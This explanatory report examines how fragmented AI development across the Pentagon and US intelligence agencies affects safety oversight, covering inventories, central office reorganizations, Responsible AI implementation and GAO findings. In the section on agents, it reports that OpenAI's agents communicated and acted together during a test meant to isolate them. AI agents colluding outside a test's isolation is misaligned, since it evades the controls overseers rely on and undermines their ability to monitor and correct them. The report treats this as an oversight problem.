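# Fragmented AI development within a government and its effect on safety oversight

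## Who builds and who oversees AI inside a government

Governments rarely develop or buy artificial intelligence (AI) through a single body. In the United States, the Army, Navy, Air Force, defense agencies, military commands and intelligence agencies all have their own AI programs. Fragmentation here means that several bodies within one government develop or acquire AI separately, each with its own budget, staff and authority. Oversight means finding out what AI systems exist, setting rules for them, testing them, monitoring them in use, and being able to stop them. Whether fragmentation helps or hinders oversight is an open question.

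It is unclear whether fragmented AI development helps or hurts safety oversight overall, because it makes some parts of oversight easier and others harder. Systems are easier to count when they are all in one place. Flaws may be easier to catch when a second team has built something separately and gets a different result. An agency with enough independence to refuse a bad system can also conceal one.

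The Pentagon's leadership has supported both centralized and distributed control of technology development in a single document. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed *Transforming the Defense Innovation Ecosystem to Accelerate Warfighting Advantage* (2026), a memorandum issued under the name "Department of War", which the Pentagon has used as a secondary title since September 2025. The memorandum described the Pentagon's technology offices as "a tangle of overlapping organizations and confused authority" and put one chief technology officer over them. But it also includes the sentence "Innovation cannot be centralized", and the services' program offices remain responsible for delivery. Hegseth was worried about speed, not safety, but people worried about safety face the same difficulty.

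People who favor dividing AI work among agencies argue that separately built systems are unlikely to share every flaw, so one system can reveal another's flaws or replace it. They also argue that agencies with their own experts will question each other's work, while a single body in charge of everything would spread its mistakes across the government.

People who favor centralization argue that a government can't oversee AI systems it hasn't counted. They think that many separate offices will each write their own version of the same rule and spread the few qualified testers too thin. They also expect agencies that compete for money and missions to cut corners.

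### Building and overseeing are separate choices

Both positions tend to conflate the number of bodies that build AI with the number that oversee it, though the two can vary independently. Building here includes buying and adapting, since much of the AI that US agencies use starts as a commercial product. A government could have thirty agencies building AI and one inspectorate examining all of it, or a single laboratory doing all the development, overseen by four regulators that may disagree.

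GenAI.mil comes close to having one builder and one overseer. The web service offers commercial language models to the Pentagon's three million military, civilian and contract staff, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon rolls out major reforms of R&D, AI*. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), the Pentagon's central AI office, launched it in December 2025. The CDAO also leads the department's policy on AI assurance, the work of showing that a system does what it should, so it writes the policy that governs the service it supplies.

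The nearest American example of one builder with several overseers comes from outside AI. The National Reconnaissance Office builds and operates the satellites that other agencies use to collect images and signals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The office is part of both the Pentagon and the intelligence community, and it is funded through two separate intelligence budgets. The Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence therefore both have a say in what it does. A single national AI laboratory that answered to several regulators would have a similar structure.

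The plan for AI in the intelligence agencies is roughly to have many builders and one rule-setter. Each agency runs its own systems. A federal statute, summarized in PolicyRisk's *Title 50, §3334m*, makes the Director of National Intelligence responsible for common AI policies and requires the director to review them every year. One chief AI officer for the whole intelligence community sets the testing standards, and each agency must also name its own chief AI officer.

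The military and the intelligence agencies together have many builders and many overseers of AI. *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), President Trump's June 5, 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, divides up the rule-making. The Secretary of Defense revises the directive on autonomous weapons. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, and the White House budget office write a governance policy for national security systems. Each agency head then rewrites that agency's guidance to match.

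None of these examples fits its category exactly, because Congress and its auditors can investigate any of them. The distinction between building AI and overseeing it still affects what conclusions the evidence supports. If nobody can produce a full list of military AI systems, that is a reason to have one body keep count of them, but not by itself a reason to have one body build them all. Similarly, a good case for building two target-recognition systems independently does not justify having two sets of rules.

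### The American builders

The Pentagon calls its parts "components." They include the three military departments (Army, Navy and Air Force, with the Marine Corps inside the Navy's department and the Space Force inside the Air Force's), the combatant commands that run operations in a region or a specialty, and the defense agencies that provide services such as mapping to the rest of the department. Two 2024 meetings on carrying out the department's AI strategy drew people from 44 Pentagon organizations, which gives some idea of how many organizations are involved.

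Current policy encourages these bodies to build, and the Department of War's (2026) AI strategy includes the heading "Competition > Centralized Planning". The strategy, which Hegseth signed on January 9, required every military department, combatant command, defense agency and field activity to name at least three AI projects of its own within 30 days. These were to follow seven "pace-setting projects" that the central office supports.

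The intelligence community spans several departments. Of its 18 members, two are independent and 16 belong to six departments, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The two independent members are the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. Nine of the 16 are in the Pentagon: four agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, and the intelligence branches of the five armed services. An AI tool at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency therefore falls under the AI policies of both the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence.

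This division is older than AI, and it was deliberate. When Congress created the CIA in 1947, the armed services kept their existing intelligence organizations because military leaders doubted that an outside agency could give commanders flexible and sufficient support. According to the Belfer Center's *Defense Intelligence*, the Pentagon created the Defense Intelligence Agency in 1961 to coordinate the various streams of intelligence. The Pentagon thus added another body to deal with having too many, and something similar has happened with AI.

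### The American overseers

The CDAO is the overseer closest to military AI. Its officials describe their method as a federated approach, in which a central office issues guidance and each component carries it out. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the auditing arm of Congress, reported in its October 2026 survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, that the CDAO supplies the policy for Responsible AI and the components find the people and resources to put it into practice. Responsible AI is the Pentagon's name for its program to make AI systems safe, lawful and trustworthy. The federated approach therefore centralizes the writing of rules but leaves much of the rest of oversight to the organizations that build the AI.

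The central office's charter, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 5105.89 Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2024), lets the office set department-wide policy and obtain reports and information. The office must coordinate each new policy across the Pentagon before issuing it, and it can assign a task to an Army or Navy official only through the Secretary of that military department. The charter lists no power to halt a component's system. A general clause gives the office the Defense Secretary's authority within its assigned duties, so a determined Defense Secretary could probably find a way to halt one through the office, but those duties are mostly to advise, guide, support and speed up adoption.

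The Director of National Intelligence has a comparable position among the 18 spy agencies, most of which belong to departments run by other officials. The director's office, ODNI, describes its core mission as "harmonizing" the agencies' work. The statute on AI policy requires the director to set common rules, but in March 2026 the office was still developing a policy framework and standards for AI adoption, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026).

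Inspectors general work inside a department but report on it independently. The Pentagon has one for the whole department, and the Army, Navy and Air Force also have auditors general. GAO is outside the executive branch and usually starts work because a congressional committee asks. Its October 2026 survey began with a provision in a 2024 Senate report on the annual defense bill. Inspectors and auditors can get documents, interview officials and publish what they find, but they cannot give orders. So in the same survey, GAO asked Congress to consider directing the Pentagon to carry out recommendations on AI that GAO had already made.

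Congress can compel agencies to act. Its armed services, intelligence and appropriations committees write the laws and control the money, and they have sometimes dictated who reports to whom. For fiscal year 2024, Congress required the head of the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, to report directly to the Secretary of Defense, after officials had complained that a lower position reduced the unit's influence. This power is strong, but Congress mostly uses it once a year, in an annual bill.

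Under NSPM-11, day-to-day responsibility falls to commanders, directors and agency heads, who remain accountable for lawful use at every level of command. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, Vinh Nguyen, who was the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, and Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on emerging technology, both regard this as sound in principle. Horowitz adds that such accountability works only if the people enforcing it respect institutional checks and balances.

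### The Pentagon's central AI office

The Pentagon has reorganized its central AI office repeatedly since 2018. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) describes most of these changes.

It began as the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, which the department set up by a memorandum of June 27, 2018. The center sat under the Chief Information Officer, who runs the department's information technology, and was responsible for coordinating only those AI projects that cost more than $15 million a year. It also built its own AI projects from the start, in predictive maintenance, disaster relief and troop health. Project Maven, which detects objects in imagery and video, was already a year old when the center opened.

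In December 2021 Deputy Secretary Kathleen Hicks ordered the merger that created the CDAO, which opened on February 1, 2022. It combined the Joint AI Center, the Chief Data Officer, the Defense Digital Service (a group of software specialists) and the team behind Advana, a large data platform. The new office gained authority over strategy and policy for data, analytics and AI across the department, and its chief reported directly to the Deputy Secretary instead of the Chief Information Officer. Hicks later said the aim was an "empowered" office.

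Hicks had asked for a charter setting out the office's powers by June 1, 2022. In November 2024, the DoD Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office* reported that the charter had still been a draft two years after that deadline. The evaluators concluded that the rest of the department had no clear definition of the office's role. They found more than 60 directives, memorandums and other authoritative documents that still gave duties to the four organizations that no longer existed separately. The draft charter and its accompanying draft instruction dealt with six of those documents.

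Hicks had made the CDAO responsible for "enabling digital infrastructure", while the Chief Information Officer was responsible for information systems. Officials from the two offices told the evaluators that they disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" covered, and both worried that their responsibilities overlapped. By the time of the report, the offices had begun to work on a shared database of AI spending, and the Chief Information Officer had handed over two data-sharing policies.

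The inspector general's evaluation said that the Pentagon might not be getting the full benefits of AI because it lacked a plan and a policy. The CDAO proposed a different explanation, that the department's "organizationally siloed structure" might keep components from adopting AI uniformly. The inspector general declined to make the change, saying the evaluation had produced no evidence for it. But the evaluators had set out to assess the central office's work on policy, and they list interviews only with headquarters offices, not with any military service. They found that the overseer's role was poorly defined but did not examine whether the number of builders made matters worse.

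Hicks signed the charter on November 18, 2024, four days after the report came out. The charter formally raised the office's position again by having its chief report directly to the Secretary of Defense. But according to the Congressional Research Service, the chief in practice reported to the Deputy Secretary until the following summer.

On August 14, 2025, Hicks's successor, Steve Feinberg, moved the CDAO under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The office kept the duties Congress had given it by law but lost its direct line to the top of the department, which the Congressional Research Service calls "an effective demotion". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had been the Joint AI Center's first director, said the move signaled to the force that AI was not a priority. Supporters expected it to join research and fielding in one organization, and a defense official told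 MeriTalk that it would add no layers of review. Senior leaders and technical staff had been leaving the office since the start of the year. The move also affects oversight, because the office that wrote the department's AI safety guidance now reports to the official responsible for getting new technology to the troops quickly.

The CDAO regained some authority in January 2026, when Hegseth's AI strategy allowed it to direct the release of any department data to cleared users with a valid purpose. A component that refuses a request for data has seven days to justify itself to the under secretary. This was a real gain for an office that had always depended on the components' cooperation. The strategy also has the office track and rank AI projects by speed and impact, and it lets a monthly board, set up by the under secretary, waive any requirement that does not come from statute. These changes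 strengthened the CDAO's ability to supply and promote AI but did not clearly increase its power over a component with an unsafe system.

The CDAO was most recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, on November 13, 2026, after Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official language. Its existing programs continue "uninterrupted", according to the Pentagon announcement carried in Newsroom America's *Department of War Renames CDAO as Super Intelligence Office* (2026). Vincent (2026) pointed out in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the new term does not change existing AI regulations, although the office now publishes less about who works there. Nearly every document on the subject still calls it the CDAO.

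In March 2022, a few weeks after the merger, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommended that the Pentagon issue guidance defining each service's and agency's responsibilities when they work together on AI. The Pentagon agreed. The 2024 charter covered the central office's role, but the Pentagon has not issued a companion directive on the roles of the services and agencies, and the charter needed rewriting after the 2025 move. In August 2026, officials told GAO they expected to finish both documents by April 2027.

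## Finding out which systems exist

Governments try to find out which AI systems they have by keeping an inventory, a list that one office compiles from the reports of many others. In the US government, each item is a use case, meaning one specific application of AI. According to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), CDAO officials told GAO that the Pentagon had reported 378 use cases as of February 2026. The officials said they had worked from the available data, were looking for more, and thought the total was probably higher.

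The office responsible for the Pentagon's AI policy does not know how many AI applications the Pentagon has. This is probably partly because dozens of organizations build and buy AI separately, but several of the ways in which entries go missing would also affect a government that built all its AI in one place.

### How an inventory works

The most detailed public instructions for listing AI systems are in *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office. OMB collects these lists from civilian agencies once a year. The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies are exempt, but any inventory that relies on reports from subordinate offices requires roughly the same steps.

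A program office first decides whether it has a use case. Under OMB's definition, it has one if it designs, develops, buys or uses AI in a specific way to carry out the agency's work. This includes systems in development, pilots, systems in operation and systems retired since the last inventory. The definition covers AI built by contractors or by the agency's own staff, whether it stands alone or is part of a larger product. An office that is unsure whether it has a use case should report it.

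The office then fills in a form describing the problem the AI is meant to solve, the system's outputs, the vendor and the data behind the model. The office must also answer questions about testing, independent review, monitoring and fail-safes if the agency rates a deployed use as high-impact, which roughly means that AI is the main basis for a decision with serious effects on people.

Each agency gathers these entries, sends them to OMB, and posts a public version on its own website. The agency may remove from the public version anything the law allows it to withhold, but it may not remove information to avoid embarrassment. OMB then merges the agencies' lists. It published the combined 2025 inventory in April 2026.

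The final review is the weakest step. OMB works with agencies to check their submissions against the required data fields, which can catch incomplete forms but is much less likely to catch incorrect ones. OMB's instructions also don't assign anyone to look for systems that no office reported.

### Where entries go missing

Some systems are missing from inventories because people disagree about what counts as AI. For its March 2022 report, GAO surveyed 39 organizations across the Pentagon and found no consistent definition of AI and no consistent method of identifying, tracking or reporting it. A central office can reduce this problem, which fragmentation makes worse. The CDAO issued a common vocabulary in September 2023, and GAO accepted that as carrying out its recommendation.

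But a single central definition can also produce large swings in the number of reported AI uses. Officials at NASA and the Department of Energy told GAO for a 2025 report that their totals had fallen in 2024 because new guidance clarified what counted as research and development. NASA listed 18 use cases that year. In 2025 it listed 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. A NASA spokeswoman said that the agency's strategy and actual use had not changed much, and that NASA had started to include research uses it had previously left out. The count rose more than twentyfold even though NASA is a single agency and was following one set of instructions.

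AI is harder to identify when it is part of a larger product. The Joint AI Center, the CDAO's predecessor, told Congress in 2021 that AI was difficult to track because it was a capability embedded in other systems rather than a distinct type of system. A program manager who buys a maintenance package with a prediction feature may never think of it as AI. The Pentagon's budget rules also exempt organizations from reporting AI spending embedded in weapon systems as information technology, because that spending is not readily identifiable in the budget.

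Civilian agencies do have to report embedded AI, but OMB lets them group 20 common commercial uses, such as drafting documents, generating code and managing cybersecurity controls. An agency can report each of these uses once, no matter how many of its offices do it. OMB considered listing every instance impractical, which seems right when a word processor comes with AI built in. But one entry can then cover a great deal of activity. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had deployed at least one chatbot to 10,000 or more employees in 2025.

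Restricted or classified entries can be missing from the public version of an inventory or from the central office's own records. The Justice Department acknowledges that its 2025 inventory is incomplete because information-sharing restrictions led it to withhold some material, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. The public can't see that material, though OMB may still have the full list. In the Pentagon's 2021 inventory, the central office lacked the classified entries because nobody had finished converting the relevant budget documents into machine-readable form. The Joint AI Center could not estimate how many activities it had missed.

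The remaining gaps are deliberate. OMB excludes most basic and applied research, as well as AI that is part of national security systems, which include those for intelligence and military command. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) adds that the inventories do not account for AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting effort.

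Entries can also disappear from one year to the next. FedScoop reported that the FBI's use of Amazon Rekognition, an image-analysis service, appeared in the 2023 inventory but not in the Justice Department's 2024 inventory. Under the *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories*, agencies were supposed to mark discontinued uses as no longer in use, though they could remove any that no longer met the criteria. A reader cannot tell from the missing entry alone whether the FBI stopped using the service, reclassified it or withheld it.

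### The Pentagon's count

Congress demanded the Pentagon's 2021 inventory because it was concerned about a lack of coordination among the department's "myriad of AI programs", and it gave the Joint AI Center 120 days to complete it. The center reported 685 project and budget accounts that included AI-related activities. Only 135 of those activities had appeared in the Pentagon's information technology budget submission, so a search of that submission alone would have missed about four fifths of them.

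The 2021 inventory counted lines of funding, including money for things that support AI, while the later figure of 378, from 2026, counts applications. One budget line can pay for several applications, and one application can draw on several lines, so the two numbers don't show whether the Pentagon's use of AI grew or fell, although it would be very surprising if it had not grown.

The center planned a second phase that would add classified work, operations and maintenance, and better funding data, using a web form to collect information from the components. GAO wanted a roadmap for this work, and the Pentagon produced one after OMB asked for a plan to track AI investments. By 2026 the department had a roadmap, a common vocabulary and five years of experience, but its officials still believed their count was too low. The CDAO's charter entitles it to information from the components, but that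 does not help much when a manager has not noticed that a product contains AI.

### The civilian comparison

Many groups in the civilian agencies build AI systems, and one office merges the agencies' lists of them. In a December 2023 review, GAO found that 20 of 23 large agencies had reported about 1,200 current and planned AI use cases for fiscal year 2022, of which about 200 were in use. Despite central instructions, 15 of the 20 inventories had incomplete or inaccurate data, and two included things that the agencies later decided were not AI.

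Since then the lists have grown quickly. In *AI in Action* (2025), Clare Martorana, then the federal chief information officer, put the 2024 total at more than 1,700 uses across 37 agencies. Late submissions raised it to 2,133. The 2025 total was 3,611, which Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) described as an increase of 105%. Brookings put the growth at 69%, which is the better estimate because it starts from the updated 2024 count rather than an early count of 1,757. Leaving NASA out of both years lowers the growth to about 51%.

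Even that figure mixes new AI with better reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analyzed the inventory, told FedScoop that the explanation for the increase was "probably both and also NASA." Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of the 3,611 entries, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026), so not every entry is a working system.

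The entries are also often incomplete. Brookings found that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency was managing risk. Some agencies do not keep the identification numbers that would let a reader follow a system from year to year. An overseer with a complete list of names could still learn little about which systems were dangerous.

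Despite its faults, the civilian inventory is something outsiders can check, and the Pentagon has no public equivalent. NASA, a far smaller organization, reported more use cases in 2025 than the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. NASA may divide its work into smaller entries, and it includes a lot of research, but the comparison still supports Pentagon officials' suspicion that their count of 378 is low.

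A full public list of military AI could show adversaries what American forces can do, which is a good reason not to publish one. That reason is weaker for private reports to OMB, which already expects some from the Pentagon. OMB's 2025 instructions exempt only the intelligence agencies from reporting waivers, which are decisions to excuse a particular use of AI from a required safeguard. OMB could therefore learn that the Pentagon had waived a safeguard without having the inventory that would put the waiver in context.

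### The intelligence agencies

Much less is known about the intelligence agencies. They are exempt from the civilian inventory, and there appears to be no public total of their use cases.

The rules for what the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies report internally are also changing. In June 2026, the White House issued NSPM-11, which rescinded the previous administration's memorandum on AI in national security and the guidance issued under it. NSPM-11 gave OMB and the Committee on National Security Systems 90 days, until early September, to issue a replacement policy with reporting requirements. The policy is supposed to resemble the civilian rules as far as appropriate. If it does, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies would have to keep inventories much like the civilian ones, presumably with classified sections.

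The same memorandum could also make counting harder because it tells agencies that customize or develop AI to share it across the national security agencies where possible. Sharing should reduce duplicate work, but a shared model might appear on five agencies' lists, or on none if each agency assumes another has reported it. A central office would need to record who owns each model as well as who uses it.

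### How much of the list reviewers could cover

To see why an undercount matters, suppose that one reviewer can examine 20 AI systems a year, that each use case is one system, and that the Pentagon has 600 systems, of which 378 are on the list. Only the 378 is a real figure.

| Reviewers | Systems examined in a year | Share of the 378 listed | Share of a true total of 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60 | 16% | 10% |
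| 10 | 200 | 53% | 33% |
| 19 | 378 | 100% | 63% |

Three reviewers would need more than six years to go through the list once. Ten would cover about a third of the Pentagon's AI systems in a year, but the office would believe they had covered over half. Nineteen could finish the list in a year, and the office could then report full coverage even though 222 systems missing from the list had not been reviewed.

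The first two staffing levels come from the Pentagon's Responsible AI division, which had filled three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The division also has other work, so the example probably overstates its capacity.

Reviewers may not need to examine every system, since a tool that sorts email needs less attention than one that picks out targets. About 12% of the civilian use cases in 2025 were high-impact. If the same share applied to the Pentagon's 378 use cases, about 46 would be high-impact, and three reviewers could examine all of them within a year. The military share is probably higher, but a small staff could still accomplish a lot by examining the riskiest systems first.

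That strategy works only if the risky systems are on the list. In 2021 the Pentagon's inventory left out classified work, and AI inside weapons was among the hardest to find. If the same kinds of system are still missing, reviewers would be choosing from a list that lacks many of the systems they most want to see.

### One entry can stand for many agents

Use cases are an awkward unit for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. An entry for an agent that plans supply deliveries might describe one copy of the software or a thousand running at once. The Pentagon use cases that GAO examined for its October 2026 report included agentic AI.

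The difference matters because agents can affect one another. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, found in August 2026 that large numbers of OpenAI's agents had communicated and acted together during a test that was supposed to isolate them. Testing one copy by itself might not reveal such behavior.

A reviewer overseeing agents would want to know how many can run at the same time, which accounts and tools they can use, and whether they can exchange messages. OMB's 2025 form has no field for any of these. Adding the fields would be easy, but the answers could change from hour to hour, so reviewers would need live records from the systems as well as an annual inventory. A single national laboratory running thousands of agents would face the same problem, although its records would all be in one place.

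### When the central office discloses less

A central office that keeps track of government AI may not share what it knows, although people who want such an office tend to assume it will. The Pentagon's central office has recently become less forthcoming. After it became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026, its redesigned website named only its head, Cameron Stanley, and the principal deputy, Andy Mapes. Earlier versions had listed other officials and positions, Vincent reported.

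Pentagon spokespersons also declined to confirm who was running the Maven Smart System, the software that commands across the military use to combine intelligence and follow events on the battlefield. An anonymous source said the program's director, appointed that summer, no longer held the job and several other senior posts were vacant. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official, agreed that reorganizing is normal but said that "who runs a program like Maven isn't a minor detail."

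A sparse website is weak evidence about oversight inside the government. The office may have removed names because people had left, and Congress and GAO can still ask for an organization chart. But commanders, contractors and legislators need to know whom to call when a system malfunctions, and for Maven they depend on a single office. If that office stops responding, the system's other users cannot easily take its place.

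Separate agencies can also disclose less. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that the Department of Veterans Affairs had published less in 2025 than in 2024 about how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses of AI. But this did not affect what other agencies published, and Friedler could spot the change because the previous year's inventory was public.

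## Common rules and how agencies apply them

In a February 2020 memorandum, before the Pentagon had a reliable count of its AI systems, the Secretary of Defense adopted common principles for safe AI that cover every component of the department. They require military AI to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. But several offices between the Secretary and the soldier or analyst who uses a system must each act before a principle has any effect.

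### One rule on its way down

The "governable" principle is the easiest to connect to safety because it is about stopping a system that goes wrong. The Department of Defense (2022) explained it in the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Strategy and Implementation Pathway*, its main plan for putting the principles into practice. Engineers must design AI so that people can detect unintended consequences and "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior".

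Suppose the Army buys software that marks vehicles in drone video. The department first has to make an official responsible for applying the principle. The Army then needs a policy that covers this kind of software. The program office has to write a requirement that engineers can implement and test, such as an alert when the error rate passes 5% and a command that shuts the software off. The contract must oblige the vendor to supply both. Finally, someone in the field has to read the alerts and be willing to shut the software off.

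The rule can weaken at the first of these steps. The 2022 plan divided the work into 64 tasks, or "lines of effort", each with a lead office. Many are concrete, but the task for weapons and other warfighting systems was to "explore whether a review procedure is needed" to keep them consistent with the principles. That may have been sensible, since the Pentagon already reviews the legality of weapons, but it replaced a firm commitment with a study.

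A component's own policy can weaken the rule again. The Pentagon told components to carry out its 2023 data and AI strategy, which supports the same principles, according to "self-assessed maturity levels", as GAO noted. An organization new to AI can reasonably start small, but the instruction also lets it judge for itself how much of the strategy it is ready for.

Program managers work from a list of requirements, a budget and a schedule. If the requirements don't include error detection or a way to shut the software off, engineers probably won't build those features and testers won't look for them. To prevent this, the 2022 plan called for guidance from the CDAO and the Pentagon's testing officials on turning the principles into "testable conjectures".

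A vendor owes the government only what their contract requires. Air Force respondents told GAO that their industry partners' proprietary models lacked transparency about data, algorithms or other characteristics, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A buyer who can't see how a model works has difficulty writing a good error alert for it. GAO had earlier recommended that the CDAO and other offices issue department-wide guidance on buying AI, and that the Army, Navy and Air Force then write their own versions with oversight processes, Airforce Technology reported. In that sequence, a delay in the department-wide guidance also delays the services' versions. In a separate review of AI purchasing, GAO found that the agencies it examined, including the Pentagon, were not yet systematically collecting lessons from the AI they had bought.

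The last step is monitoring the software in use. By then the project team may have moved on, the vendor may have updated the model, and the unit may be using the software on terrain where nobody tested it. Alerts do little good unless someone is assigned to respond to them.

A single national laboratory would not need the component's policy, but it would still need to turn principles into requirements, contracts and monitoring. Some of this weakening therefore comes from the size of government and would occur regardless of how many bodies build the AI.

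### GAO's survey of ten components

GAO's October 2026 report contains the best public evidence of how far Pentagon components apply the department's rules. GAO surveyed ten components about one AI use case each, including automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The components were the Pentagon's five armed services, two combatant commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Defense Threat Reduction Agency).

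The components did best at creating oversight bodies. Nine of the ten had set them up in their guidance or had begun to, EconoTimes reported. Seven had taken steps to establish the oversight activities that such bodies would carry out. Every component had taken at least one step to apply the governance part of Responsible AI to its chosen system.

Their answers about the systems themselves were worse. In 2021, the Pentagon organized its Responsible AI work into six tenets, including governance and warfighter trust. Four of the ten said that no requirement for their system matched these tenets. Four said their offices had not identified operational risks. Seven said someone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know.

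Those four systems may still have had safety requirements. A program office might file strict rules on error rates under ordinary engineering, or it might have written its requirements before the tenets existed. In either case, a central office would find it hard to tell whether the common rule had reached the system. The three "don't know" answers are more worrying in one respect. None of the ten said that monitoring would not happen, but some of the people answering for a system could not say who, if anyone, would monitor it.

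GAO's survey can show that a gap exists but not how common it is. GAO cautioned that its results do not generalize to the whole department, because the ten selected cases are not a random sample. Even in a random sample of ten, a result of four out of ten would be imprecise, with a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of about 12% to 74%.

The survey's dates also limit what its results can explain. Components answered between June 12 and August 14, 2025, while the Pentagon's coordinating council on Responsible AI was not meeting. The survey closed on the day the Pentagon moved the CDAO under its research chief, five months before Hegseth's AI strategy. GAO updated its case summaries through March 2026, but the survey answers describe gaps that existed before the new push for speed.

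### The council, the staff and the plan

The Responsible AI Working Council, which dates from May 2021, is the permanent working-level group where components are supposed to share information about responsible AI. CDAO officials acknowledged to GAO that it did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. They blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk management.

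Officials from four components told GAO that, while the council was not meeting, they had run into problems that collaboration could have helped with. According to Bot Mutiny, Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating tasks from the 2022 plan, and Air Force officials struggled to get practices from other components while building their own governance structure. The council has resumed meeting but has no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet, and GAO considers it "at risk of lapsing again".

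A 2023 memorandum authorized 10 positions for the CDAO's Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but the division had filled only three by February 2026, according to Oliverio. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during the restructuring that followed the office's move. GAO did not identify the seven vacant positions, so it isn't clear whether they included the ethicist.

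The implementation plan is also behind schedule. In April 2026, nearly four years after the plan came out, CDAO records showed that 35 of its 64 tasks, or 54.7%, were finished. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compared this with the department's own targets of 56% completion by fiscal year 2024, 76% by 2025 and 84% by 2026. The Pentagon was still one task short of its 2024 target. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to finish another 19 tasks by the end of September.

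Completing every task would reveal little about the safety of any weapon or intelligence tool. Appointing a Responsible AI lead in each component, one of the first tasks finished, counts as much as building a testing framework. GAO found that the CDAO tracked whether tasks were done but had no metrics for whether Responsible AI was being put into practice. DoD OIG, the Pentagon inspector general's office, had already recommended in 2024 that the CDAO publish a plan for creating performance measures with the components. The Pentagon replied with a newly approved implementation plan.

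In two new recommendations, GAO asked the CDAO to give the council a charter and to deal with the division's staffing needs. The Pentagon agreed to both by email.

### Division or a weak center?

Most of the failures in GAO's report were central ones, in tasks that the 2022 plan had assigned to the CDAO or made subject to its approval. The plan's first task was to "fully staff" the CDAO's Responsible AI office. The plan also required the council to formalize its role through a charter approved by the CDAO, and the CDAO to develop metrics for the adoption of Responsible AI. The CDAO could hire an ethicist or schedule a meeting without the consent of any Army or Navy office.

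Dividing the work among ten components made these failures worse. The Air Force needed a council because other components had practices that it lacked. If one organization had built all ten systems, its staff might have shared those practices informally, although large organizations are often bad at this too. Each component also needed its own people who understood the rules, when the central office could not fill ten posts of its own.

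The gaps in requirements and monitoring are harder to attribute. They varied between components that had the same central guidance, which suggests local differences. But the office that issued the guidance was understaffed and wasn't measuring the results, and a stronger central office might have noticed four systems without matching requirements before GAO did. Neither cause seems to explain vendor secrecy, since a single government buyer would face the same proprietary models, though it could perhaps bargain harder.

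Dividing responsibility for a rule can make it less likely to be carried out. If a rule has to pass through four steps below the department (component policy, program requirement, contract and monitoring) and survives each one 90% of the time, the chance that it survives all four is 0.9⁴, or about 66%.

With one builder and one chain of this kind, there is a 34% chance that the rule has no effect anywhere. With ten separate builders, the average protection is the same, because the rule would on average work in six or seven of them. But division makes failure in at least one builder nearly certain and failure in all of them very unlikely. The rule would work in all ten only about 1.5% of the time, and the chance of its failing in all ten would be roughly 1 in 43,000.

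The ten chains are not fully independent, because the components share central guidance and often share vendors. A bad central rule would weaken all of them. The calculation also leaves out the main way a good center can help, which is by raising the 90%. At 97% per step, the rule would survive all four steps about 89% of the time, whether there is one builder or ten.

### The case for local rules

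Headquarters staff do not always know the conditions in which others work. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. A program manager working in that environment could accept the common rule and still be unable to run the software the center recommends for following it. A local rule could require an equivalent check that Marines can carry out on the networks they have.

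This example also supports stronger central authority. The CDAO could adapt its tools for classified networks once, instead of leaving every component to invent a substitute. But the Marine Corps noticed the problem, and headquarters might not have learned of it if components had no say in how they apply the rules.

Components also use AI for different jobs. Analysts at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency can check a sample of the objects a model has marked in satellite images and correct the errors later. A tool at Cyber Command might act on a network before anyone has reviewed its output. A rule requiring "continuous monitoring" is sensible for both, but the monitoring would have to be much faster at Cyber Command.

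A government can combine common and local rules by setting a minimum that agencies can add to. The Biden administration tried this for national security in October 2024. The Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), known as NSM-25, called for governance "as consistent across agencies as is practicable and appropriate" while respecting each agency's mission. Under its accompanying framework, department heads could add to the common lists of forbidden and high-risk uses, but had to publish the categories they added, with classified annexes where necessary.

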